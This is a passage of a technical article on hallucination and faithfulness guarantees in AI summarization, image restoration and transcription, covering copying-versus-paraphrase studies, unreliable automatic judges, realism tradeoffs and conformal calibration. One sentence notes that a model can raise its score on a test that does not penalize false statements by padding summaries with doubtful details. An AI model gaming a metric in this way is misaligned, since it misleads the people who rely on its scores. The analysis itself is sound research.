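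The 2025 version allows a question or instruction before the answer, so in principle it could include a document. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers / wrong answers) − miscalibration

where the misclassification rate measures how often the model's own probabilities fail to separate valid answers from wrong ones. The middle term divides the largest number of valid answers to any prompt by the smallest number of wrong ones. If the model separates supported summaries from unsupported ones almost perfectly, the right-hand side is close to zero or negative, and the theorem forces no errors. If it separates them badly, the theorem can predict errors, but a better model could avoid them.

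Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The question contained everything needed for the answer, so the failure came from the model. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and correctly counted one.

If a test rewards a summary for every important fact it includes but doesn't penalize false statements, a model can raise its expected score by including details it may have misinterpreted.

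### Copying and paraphrasing

Extractive summaries copy the document's wording. A summary made entirely of copied sentences rarely contains false statements, but it can be disjointed. Abstractive summaries, which use new wording, generally contained more errors in experiments with early language models.

Ladhak and colleagues measured this with BART, a 2019 language model that they trained to write headlines from the first sentence of a news article. They divided the training examples into four groups by how many of the headline's words came from the article, and trained a separate model on each group. Three annotators then judged the models' headlines for 200 articles.

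| Model | Words copied from the article | Judgements of "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the most abstractive quarter | 50% | 72% |
| Second quarter | 61% | 80% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 87% |
| Trained on the most extractive quarter | 87% | 89% |
| Trained on all the examples | 76% | 83% |

The curve formed by the four models is a fair baseline for other methods. Loss Truncation, a published method for reducing hallucinations, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also increased copying, with 79.6% of the words coming from the article. A straight line between the two nearest models on the curve gives 87.8% faithfulness at that level of copying, so copying could account for the whole improvement.

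However, it was possible to make headlines more faithful without copying more. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements to pick the best of the four models' headlines for each article, 98% of the judgements were "faithful", although only 64% of the words were copied. So for most articles, at least one model had written a faithful headline. An automatic selector achieved a much smaller gain, with 84.2% faithfulness and 65% copying, but its headlines were still more faithful and less copied than those of the model trained on all the examples.

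Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied how much BART copied, without retraining it. As BART generated a summary, they multiplied the summary's probability by 2^(−L²/h²) for each copied passage of L words. With h = 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability, and copying eight divides it by 16. They could also reverse the penalty to reward copying. Annotators judged one randomly chosen sentence from each summary.

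| Rule for copying | CNN/Daily Mail: abstractiveness | CNN/Daily Mail: factual | Multi-News: abstractiveness | Multi-News: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10% | 95% | 27% | 82% |
| None | 18% | 91% | 37% | 74% |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 44% | 87% | 56% | 69% |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 71% | 77% | 76% | 54% |

One example is an article about a panda cub that made its debut on a Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. The article was clear, but the most abstractive summary made the avoidable error of reporting that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the live-streamed birth lasted five minutes.

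At 50% abstractiveness, the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail was factual 84% of the time and the one trained on Multi-News 69%. The loss of factuality from paraphrasing therefore depends heavily on the data and the model. The penalty may also exaggerate this loss, because it pushes the model towards wording to which it assigns a lower probability, whereas a person can paraphrase a sentence without finding the new wording unnatural.

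Paraphrasing can make an answer more useful but slower to check, even when the paraphrase is correct. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) studied answers to questions, ranging from lists of quotations to free rewriting. People rated the more abstractive answers as up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the cited information.

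### Larger models and unreliable judges

Larger language models weakened the link between paraphrase and error. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 225 texts from nine fields, including news, meetings, government reports and medical research. It used only texts on which an automatic judge had reported a hallucination by at least one of the models, so ordinary documents may cause fewer errors. Three annotators checked each sentence. The table shows results for six of the models.

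| Model | Sentences without factual errors | Key facts included |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 80.4% | 34.1% |
| BART | 84.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 91.8% | 41.7% |
| Mixtral | 96.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.8% | 66.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 97.4% | 50.4% |

The correlation between faithfulness and abstractiveness was −0.24 for the two oldest models, BART and Flan-T5, and −0.14 for the four larger open models. For the three proprietary models, it was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The proprietary models made few errors, so their scores varied little and a weak relationship would have been hard to detect. Paraphrasing may therefore still carry some risk, but the results contradict the idea that new wording always greatly reduces accuracy.

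The results for longer documents fit the argument that compression forces models to omit facts but not to invent them. In texts other than dialogues, the nine models included 67.0% of the key facts from short texts but only 31.7% from long ones. Their faithfulness hardly changed, from 92.1% for short texts to 93.1% for long ones. For dialogues, faithfulness fell from 91.0% for short ones to 88.0% for long ones, perhaps because it is harder to keep track of who said what in a long conversation.

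Summarization models sometimes filled gaps in the source. When Lee and colleagues replaced names, times and phone numbers in 25 booking conversations with labels such as "phone number 1", faithfulness fell for all six models they compared. GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 100% to 98%, and BART's from 82.8% to 79.0%. They attribute the drop to models replacing the labels with wrong or invented details. A faithful summary could have kept the label or left the detail out.

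Small error rates add up over a summary, as they do over a transcript. If 2.6% of Claude 2.1's sentences contained an error and the errors were independent, 23% of its ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, though, which would lower that share.

These percentages depend on the people and programs that judged the summaries. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the annotators' agreement about factual errors averaged 0.60, but was only 0.42 for medical research. The annotators had seen an automatic judge's verdict and reasons, which may account for some of their agreement. In a comparison without that help, agreement was 0.28.

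The automatic judge was much worse at finding errors made by better models. It passed 7% of the errors that annotators marked in summaries by BART and Flan-T5, but 54% of those in summaries by the proprietary models, counting each annotator's answer separately. Some of these marks may be mistakes by individual annotators, but the newer models' errors were often subtle. When the error rate measured by an automatic judge falls, part of the reason could be that the judge is missing more errors.

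The judge's scores also depend on its instructions. On medical research, GPT-4-turbo's scores had a correlation of −0.14 with human scores under one set of instructions, and 0.55 under another set that asked about each sentence separately.

All nine summarizers are several generations old, so their error rates don't describe the models in use in late 2026. Also, the medical texts were published research papers, not patient records. To learn how often its current system adds a false diagnosis, a hospital would need clinicians to compare a sample of summaries with the records, preferably before seeing an automatic verdict.

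## What can be guaranteed about faithfulness

A doctor or archivist who relies on a single output needs a guarantee about that output, not just a low average error rate. A compression program can provide the strongest guarantee because it has the original and can store every difference from it, as soft pattern matching does. A program that has only a damaged picture or a noisy recording can provide only a weaker one. Two theorems describe what is lost by making such a program's output realistic.

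### Perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty

Cohen and colleagues measure how unpredictable a restoration's error remains for someone who knows the input. Their measure is the entropy power,

N = (1/2πe)·e^(2h/d)

where h is the differential entropy of the error, which rises as the error spreads over more possible values, and d is the number of values in the image. For a single number that follows a bell curve, the entropy power equals the variance. The entropy power of the posterior, N(X|Y), is the inherent uncertainty of the problem. It reflects what the degradation destroyed, and no restoration can get below it. The least uncertainty possible at a given level of realism is

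U(P) = min N(X̂ − X | Y) subject to D(X, X̂ | Y) ≤ P

Here D measures realism input by input, the stricter definition that only posterior sampling meets perfectly.

With a measure called Rényi divergence as D, Cohen and colleagues prove that

η(P)·N(X|Y) ≤ U(P) ≤ η(P)·N(X_G|Y)

where X_G follows a bell curve with the same variances and correlations as the original. The factor η(P) is close to 1 when the realism requirement is very loose and reaches 2 at perfect realism, which therefore entails at least twice the inherent uncertainty. The proof uses the entropy power inequality. If two quantities are independent, the entropy power of their difference is at least the sum of their separate entropy powers. Given the input, the output and the original are independent, and at perfect realism each has an entropy power of N(X|Y).

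In the earlier example of a number drawn from a bell curve and measured with equally strong noise, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5. Adding random variation to the posterior mean until the outputs match the posterior raises the uncertainty to 1.0. If the designer accepts a divergence of 0.25 under a different measure, the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, the uncertainty is only 0.625. For other kinds of data, the theorem gives a range rather than an exact curve like the one for squared error.

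Low uncertainty in this sense doesn't mean faithful output. A program that returned the same stranger's face for every blurred photograph would reach the minimum, because a fixed output shifts the error without spreading it. Entropy power also ignores how far apart the possibilities are. Suppose the smudge is a 6 (near 0) with probability 0.7 or an 8 (near 1) with probability 0.3, and digits of each kind vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The inherent uncertainty is then about 0.0003, and it would be the same if the 6 and the 8 were twice as far apart. Posterior sampling raises it to about 0.0014, a fourfold increase that the theorem allows, but you can't tell from either figure that 42% of the digits are wrong.

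Cohen and colleagues also compared programs for enlarging photographs and filling in missing areas. No program combined low uncertainty with high realism. This supports the tradeoff only indirectly. Entropy is hard to estimate for whole images, so they used an upper bound, and most of their realism scores rate a picture without comparing it to the posterior.

### Small changes that alter a restored face

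Many restorers, including GFPGAN, always return the same output for the same input. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove that such a program becomes unstable as it approaches this strict kind of realism. They measure stability by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which

‖f(y₁) − f(y₂)‖ ≤ K·‖y₁ − y₂‖

for every pair of inputs y₁ and y₂, where f is the restorer. If K is 50, a small change to the input can change the output 50 times as much. Whenever the degradation is not invertible,

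K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of genuine (original, input) pairs and that of the program's (output, input) pairs, and m₁ and m₂ are positive constants. As W approaches zero, K grows without limit.

For example, suppose the smudges differ only by faint specks that have nothing to do with the digit. A program that uses no random numbers but has to print an 8 for 30% of them can only choose the digit based on the specks, so moving one speck can turn a 6 into an 8.

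Realism across all outputs doesn't cause this instability by itself. In the bell-curve example, multiplying the reading by 0.71 gives perfectly realistic outputs overall, and K is only 0.71. The theorem applies when the outputs must also fit their own inputs as genuine originals would. It doesn't apply to a program that draws random numbers, because those numbers, rather than the specks, determine the digit. The theorem doesn't give values for m₁ and m₂, so a buyer can't use it to work out how unstable a particular product is.

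To show the practical risk, Ohayon and colleagues shrank 1,000 celebrity portraits to 32 by 32 pixels and added noise. They searched for barely visible changes to these inputs that would lead a classifier to label the restored faces female. A second classifier labelled 63.3% of the faces restored by GFPGAN female before the changes and 72.2% after them, and some of the altered faces had gained makeup or jewellery. For a network trained only for pixel accuracy, the share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. Ordinary noise would rarely produce such changes, but someone who wanted to influence an identification could.

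### What matching the measurements guarantees

A restorer can promise that its output agrees with its input. *Text-guided Explorable Image Super-resolution* (2024) gives a formula for correcting any proposed image x̄ so that it fits a noise-free input y:

x̂ = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)x̄

A is the degradation, A⁺ is its pseudoinverse and I leaves an image unchanged. The first term is the part that the data fix, and the second is the open part of the proposal. In the earlier two-pixel scan, the data fix only the sum, 10. If a network proposes (9, 4), which sums to 13, it contradicts the data. The open part of the proposal is (2.5, −2.5), and adding it to the fixed part, (5, 5), gives (7.5, 2.5), which sums to 10. *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems* (2018) builds this restriction into the network, so that the network can change only the open part.

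The guarantee covers only the sum of the two pixels. The difference of 5 between them is still the network's guess, and in the true image, (8, 2), the difference was 6. The match between a PULSE face and its input is limited in the same way.

The formula also requires the designer to know A, which is realistic for a hospital scanner but not for an old photograph of unknown history. In CT, the matrices are usually too large to calculate A⁺ directly, so *DM4CT* (2026), a comparison of diffusion models for CT, separates the two parts by repeated approximation.

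Noise weakens the guarantee further. If it changes the recorded sum from 10 to 11, an output that matches the data exactly will have the wrong sum. According to *Deep Decomposition Learning for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2019), noise can also make the open part harder to predict. Bhadra and colleagues give a limit on the error in the fixed part, but no such limit exists for the open part. The limit is the size of the noise divided by √μ, where μ measures how strongly the scanner registers the faintest component that the program keeps. For the sum of two pixels, μ is 2, so a noise of 1 shifts the fixed part by at most 0.71, or half a brightness level per pixel.

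Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, derive limits for the whole image by considering every realistic original that fits the input to within the noise. If diam is the largest distance between two of these originals, then

½·diam ≤ largest possible error ≤ diam

The lower limit applies to every program, and the upper limit applies to programs whose outputs are realistic and match the data. Suppose two pixels each have a brightness from 0 to 10, and the data give only their sum, which is 10. The possible originals range from (0, 10) to (10, 0), which are 14.1 apart. A grey answer of (5, 5) is off by at most 7.1, while a sharp answer of (10, 0) can be off by 14.1.

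In one experiment, a network learned to enlarge handwritten digits from noisy, shrunken copies, with no 1s, 3s or 4s in its training set. It turned a 4 into a clean 9 that, when shrunk, matched the input to within the noise, so a check against the input would not have caught the error. The same type of network, trained and tested without noise, made no such errors on the first 100 test digits, even though its training set lacked the same digits. Without noise, even tiny differences between the shrunken digits could be used to tell them apart.

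For real scans, nobody knows the full set of possible originals. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain images for pairs that an eightfold-accelerated scanner couldn't distinguish and found none. The scanner can still miss things, however, because they were able to construct such pairs by removing the measurable part of a lesion and pasting the rest into another patient's scan. A cyst still looked real after its measurable part was removed, and a reconstruction network left it out of the image. A larger mass was badly distorted because much of it was measurable and had therefore been removed.

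A radiologist could use this procedure to check whether a fast scan could hide a particular kind of lesion. If the pasted version no longer looks like tissue, a reconstruction that matches the data can't have falsely added or erased that lesion. The result applies only to one lesion in one place, and a person has to judge whether the image looks real.

### Ranges calibrated on known originals

Conformal prediction gives each output a range or a set of answers and adjusts its size using cases whose originals are known. Suppose a hospital has 99 restored scans with their originals and wants a range for the brightness of one pixel that is right 90% of the time. It sorts the 99 errors at that pixel from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

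⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where n is the number of known cases, α is the accepted failure rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the 90th error is 12 brightness levels, every new output gets a range of 12 levels either side. The new scan's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the range at least 90% of the time.

This argument holds for any network, though the ranges are wider for a poor one. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from the same group of patients. A new scanner or a different hospital can break that assumption without any visible sign.

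Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, extend the idea to all the pixels of an image. Their network predicts a value f for each pixel, along with rough distances l below and u above it. Calibration multiplies both distances by the same number λ, so the range becomes

[f − λl, f + λu]

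The program chooses the smallest λ for which

average share of pixels missed + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) ≤ α

The square root allows for an unlucky choice of calibration images, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails because of such a choice. If α and δ are both 0.1 and there are 500 calibration images, the square root is 0.048, so the ranges may miss at most 5.2% of the calibration pixels. Suppose they miss 7% when λ is 1.5 and 5% when λ is 2. Then λ = 2 meets the limit, and a pixel with a predicted value of 100 and rough distances of 10 and 20 gets a range from 80 to 140. With only 100 images, the square root is 0.107, which is more than α, so no λ is large enough. In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues used tighter formulas that need less data.

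They tested the method on two kinds of microscopy and on accelerated MRI. In one knee scan, the ranges were wide over a patch where the network had invented a structure, so a radiologist would have seen a warning in a map of their widths. But each range describes only one pixel. For a smudge that is either a 6 or an 8, the ranges would show that a few pixels could be black or white, but not that those pixels change together or that only two digits are possible.

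Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, calibrate ranges for larger features. They describe an image by wavelets or shearlets, patterns that represent edges and textures of different sizes and directions. The hallucination score for a feature is the average of

min(max(|predicted − true| − R, 0), θ)

where R is the calibrated radius of the range and θ is a cap that prevents one extreme error from dominating. If the prediction is 10, the true value is 17 and R is 5, the feature scores 2. If the true value is 14, it scores 0.

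Calculating the score requires the true image, so a laboratory can use it to choose between networks but not to check a new patient's scan. Li and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy can have different hallucination scores. Calibration makes every network miss roughly the same share of features, so the differences mainly reflect how far the misses fall outside the range. The averages don't account for what a feature represents, so an invented texture in the sky can count as much as one in a tumour.

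### Why average coverage does not vouch for one digit or one patient

A coverage guarantee is an average over cases, so the failures can all fall on the hardest ones. On the earlier page where one digit in ten is a smudge, a program that always answers "6" for a smudge is wrong on only 3% of all digits. It meets a 95% coverage guarantee, even though it is right about only 70% of the smudges.

A guarantee that holds on average across patients can still fail for a whole group of them. If 50 of 1,000 people have a tumour, ranges that fail for all 50 and succeed for everyone else still cover 95% of patients. A guarantee about pixels is even weaker. Covering 90% of the pixels in a million-pixel scan allows 100,000 misses, and five pixels can be enough to turn a 6 into an 8. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee can hold while the ranges systematically miss the most difficult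 pixels, and they use a separate measure to check for this.

Calibrating smudges separately would help, because a program can recognise a smudge from the input. With a target of 95%, it would have to answer "6 or 8" for the smudge. But each group needs enough known cases. For 99% coverage, the position in the sorted list is ⌈0.99(n + 1)⌉, where n is the number of known cases in the group. This position exceeds n unless there are at least 99 cases. A hospital may not have 99 examples of a rare tumour in scans from the same machine. Even with enough examples, the guarantee would hold only on average over many similar patients, and the range for the next one might still be wrong.

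### What disagreement between samples reveals

A program can also show several posterior samples, which reveal plausible alternatives that pixel ranges don't. If a digit differs between samples, the input didn't determine it.

Agreement among samples is weaker evidence, because they can all miss the same possibility. If a possibility has posterior probability p, all k samples miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. A lesion with a 5% probability would be absent from all ten samples 60% of the time, and a radiologist would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The calculation assumes that the program samples from the correct posterior. If its training data lacked a disease, the disease may never appear, however many samples are drawn.

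Iagaru and colleagues prove a stronger result for programs whose outputs are realistic and match the data. If all the samples for an input lie within a distance η of one another, and η is less than half the largest distance between possible originals, then the program hallucinates for at least one of those originals. Close agreement among samples is therefore a warning sign when the input could have come from very different originals. The theorem treats every possible original alike, however improbable, so it can't be used to estimate how often the program will hallucinate.

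Their digit experiment shows the same danger in a network without random sampling. After the network turned the 4 into a 9, the researchers shrank the 9 and added noise in 50 different ways. All these inputs could also have come from the 4, but the network returned a 9 every time. In another test, a diffusion model enlarged satellite images, and its samples could all differ from the original as well as from one another. Disagreement among samples therefore indicates uncertainty, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is correct.

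A program that returns only one answer can still produce alternatives if someone slightly alters its input. Ohayon and colleagues did this with GFPGAN, and nearly identical pictures produced faces that differed in hair and apparent sex. They offer these faces as illustrations, and nothing ensures that each appears in proportion to how likely it is.

### Quotations checked by string matching

A program can check the quotations in a text summary without statistics, by searching the source for each exact sequence of characters and rejecting any quotation it doesn't find. It is safer still to have the language model supply only the start and end positions of a passage and have ordinary software copy the text between them, because the copied words then can't differ from the source.

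The check guarantees the wording of a summary but not its meaning. If a document contains the sentence "we found no evidence that the drug works", a summary could quote only "the drug works" and still pass. A summary can also attribute a real quotation to the wrong speaker, or join two real fragments into a sentence that nobody wrote. Requiring the summary to quote whole sentences prevents some of these errors but makes it longer.

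Software that checks for exact matches usually has to ignore line breaks and differences in spacing, which is harmless. But if it allowed a few wrong characters, Molina would again pass for Medina. The source text must also be correct. If OCR software has already changed the surname, an exact match only shows that the summary repeats the mistake.

Programs can check names and numbers in a paraphrase in the same way. A dose that appears nowhere in the patient's record was either invented or calculated, and is worth checking in both cases. But a match proves little, since the same number may belong to another drug.

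### Filtering claims with a conformal guarantee

Paraphrases need a test of meaning. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into separate claims, score each claim for confidence and delete those below a threshold. They choose the threshold so that

P(the reference supports everything that remains) ≥ 1 − α

The reference can be an encyclopedia or, for a summary, the source document.

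Suppose people have checked nine summaries and recorded the highest confidence score of any false claim in each: 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.90. For a failure rate of 20%, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, because ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the program keeps only claims that score above 0.62. A tenth summary will contain a false claim after filtering only if one of its false claims scores above 0.62. If all ten summaries are exchangeable, the chance of this is at most two in ten.

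Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers by GPT-4. The best practical way they found to score a claim was to ask the model for five more answers and count how many contained it. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, but filtering removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and filtering removed a quarter of the claims. One answer about the name John Estes listed four people, and filtering left only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes.

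They used only 50 questions of each kind, half for calibration and half for testing. When they repeated the random split 1,000 times, the results averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. An organisation that calibrates once on so few examples could do noticeably better or worse than it promised.

An empty answer meets the guarantee, so the method does not protect against omissions. Deletion can also create an error. If a filter removes "The patient's brother has diabetes" and leaves "He takes insulin", the reader will think the patient takes insulin. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that recombining the remaining claims neither adds nor removes a claim, but that assumption fails in this example.

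Later papers deal with chains of reasoning, in which one statement depends on another. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which each remaining step must follow from the steps kept before it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this guarantee requires knowing the true dependencies between statements, which may be unavailable in practice. The guarantees also still require exchangeability, which *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) assumes for the prompts, answers, claims and labels together. A threshold calibrated on news summaries therefore carries no guarantee for medical records.

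### Language models as judges

Many developers ask another language model whether an output is faithful. This judge can find errors, but its verdict alone guarantees nothing, because it can make mistakes too, by missing errors or reporting ones that aren't there. Li and colleagues raise this objection to a score for restored images, in which a language model rates hallucination from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated well with those of 11 people but have no formal mathematical basis. Training a model to decline when it is unsure can reduce errors, but likewise doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

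A judge can still supply the confidence scores for conformal filtering. The guarantee comes from the examples people have checked, and it would hold even if the scores were random. A better judge lets the filter keep more true claims.

If the judge also labels the calibration examples, the guarantee limits how often the judge would flag an error, not how often the output is wrong. In the earlier test of summaries by proprietary models, the automatic judge missed 54% of the errors that annotators had marked. Suppose calibration with such a judge nominally guarantees that at most 10% of summaries contain an error. If each faulty summary has one error and the judge catches 46% of them, the true share could be as high as 22%.

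### The strongest promise for each task

The conformal method can be adapted to transcripts, even though they have no source text to search for a match. The recogniser would replace doubtful words with visible gaps, and people would set the threshold for doubt by checking whole transcripts against their recordings. Checking short segments instead would give a much weaker guarantee, because small error rates add up over a long recording.

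In the table, 90% is an example of a target that a user might choose.

| Task | Strongest promise available | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image enhancement | Degrading the output again reproduces the input, and calibrated ranges contain at least 90% of pixel values on average | The maker knows how the picture was degraded, noise is small, and new pictures resemble the calibration pictures | A set of known originals, and wide ranges where detail is missing, with no promise about a particular face or digit |
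| Transcription | At least 90% of transcripts contain no invented words outside the marked gaps | People have checked a random sample of comparable recordings | Checking time, and gaps that also remove some correct words, so someone must keep the recording |
| Summarization | Every quotation appears word for word in the document | The stored text of the document is correct | Longer and less readable summaries, with no protection against misleading selection |
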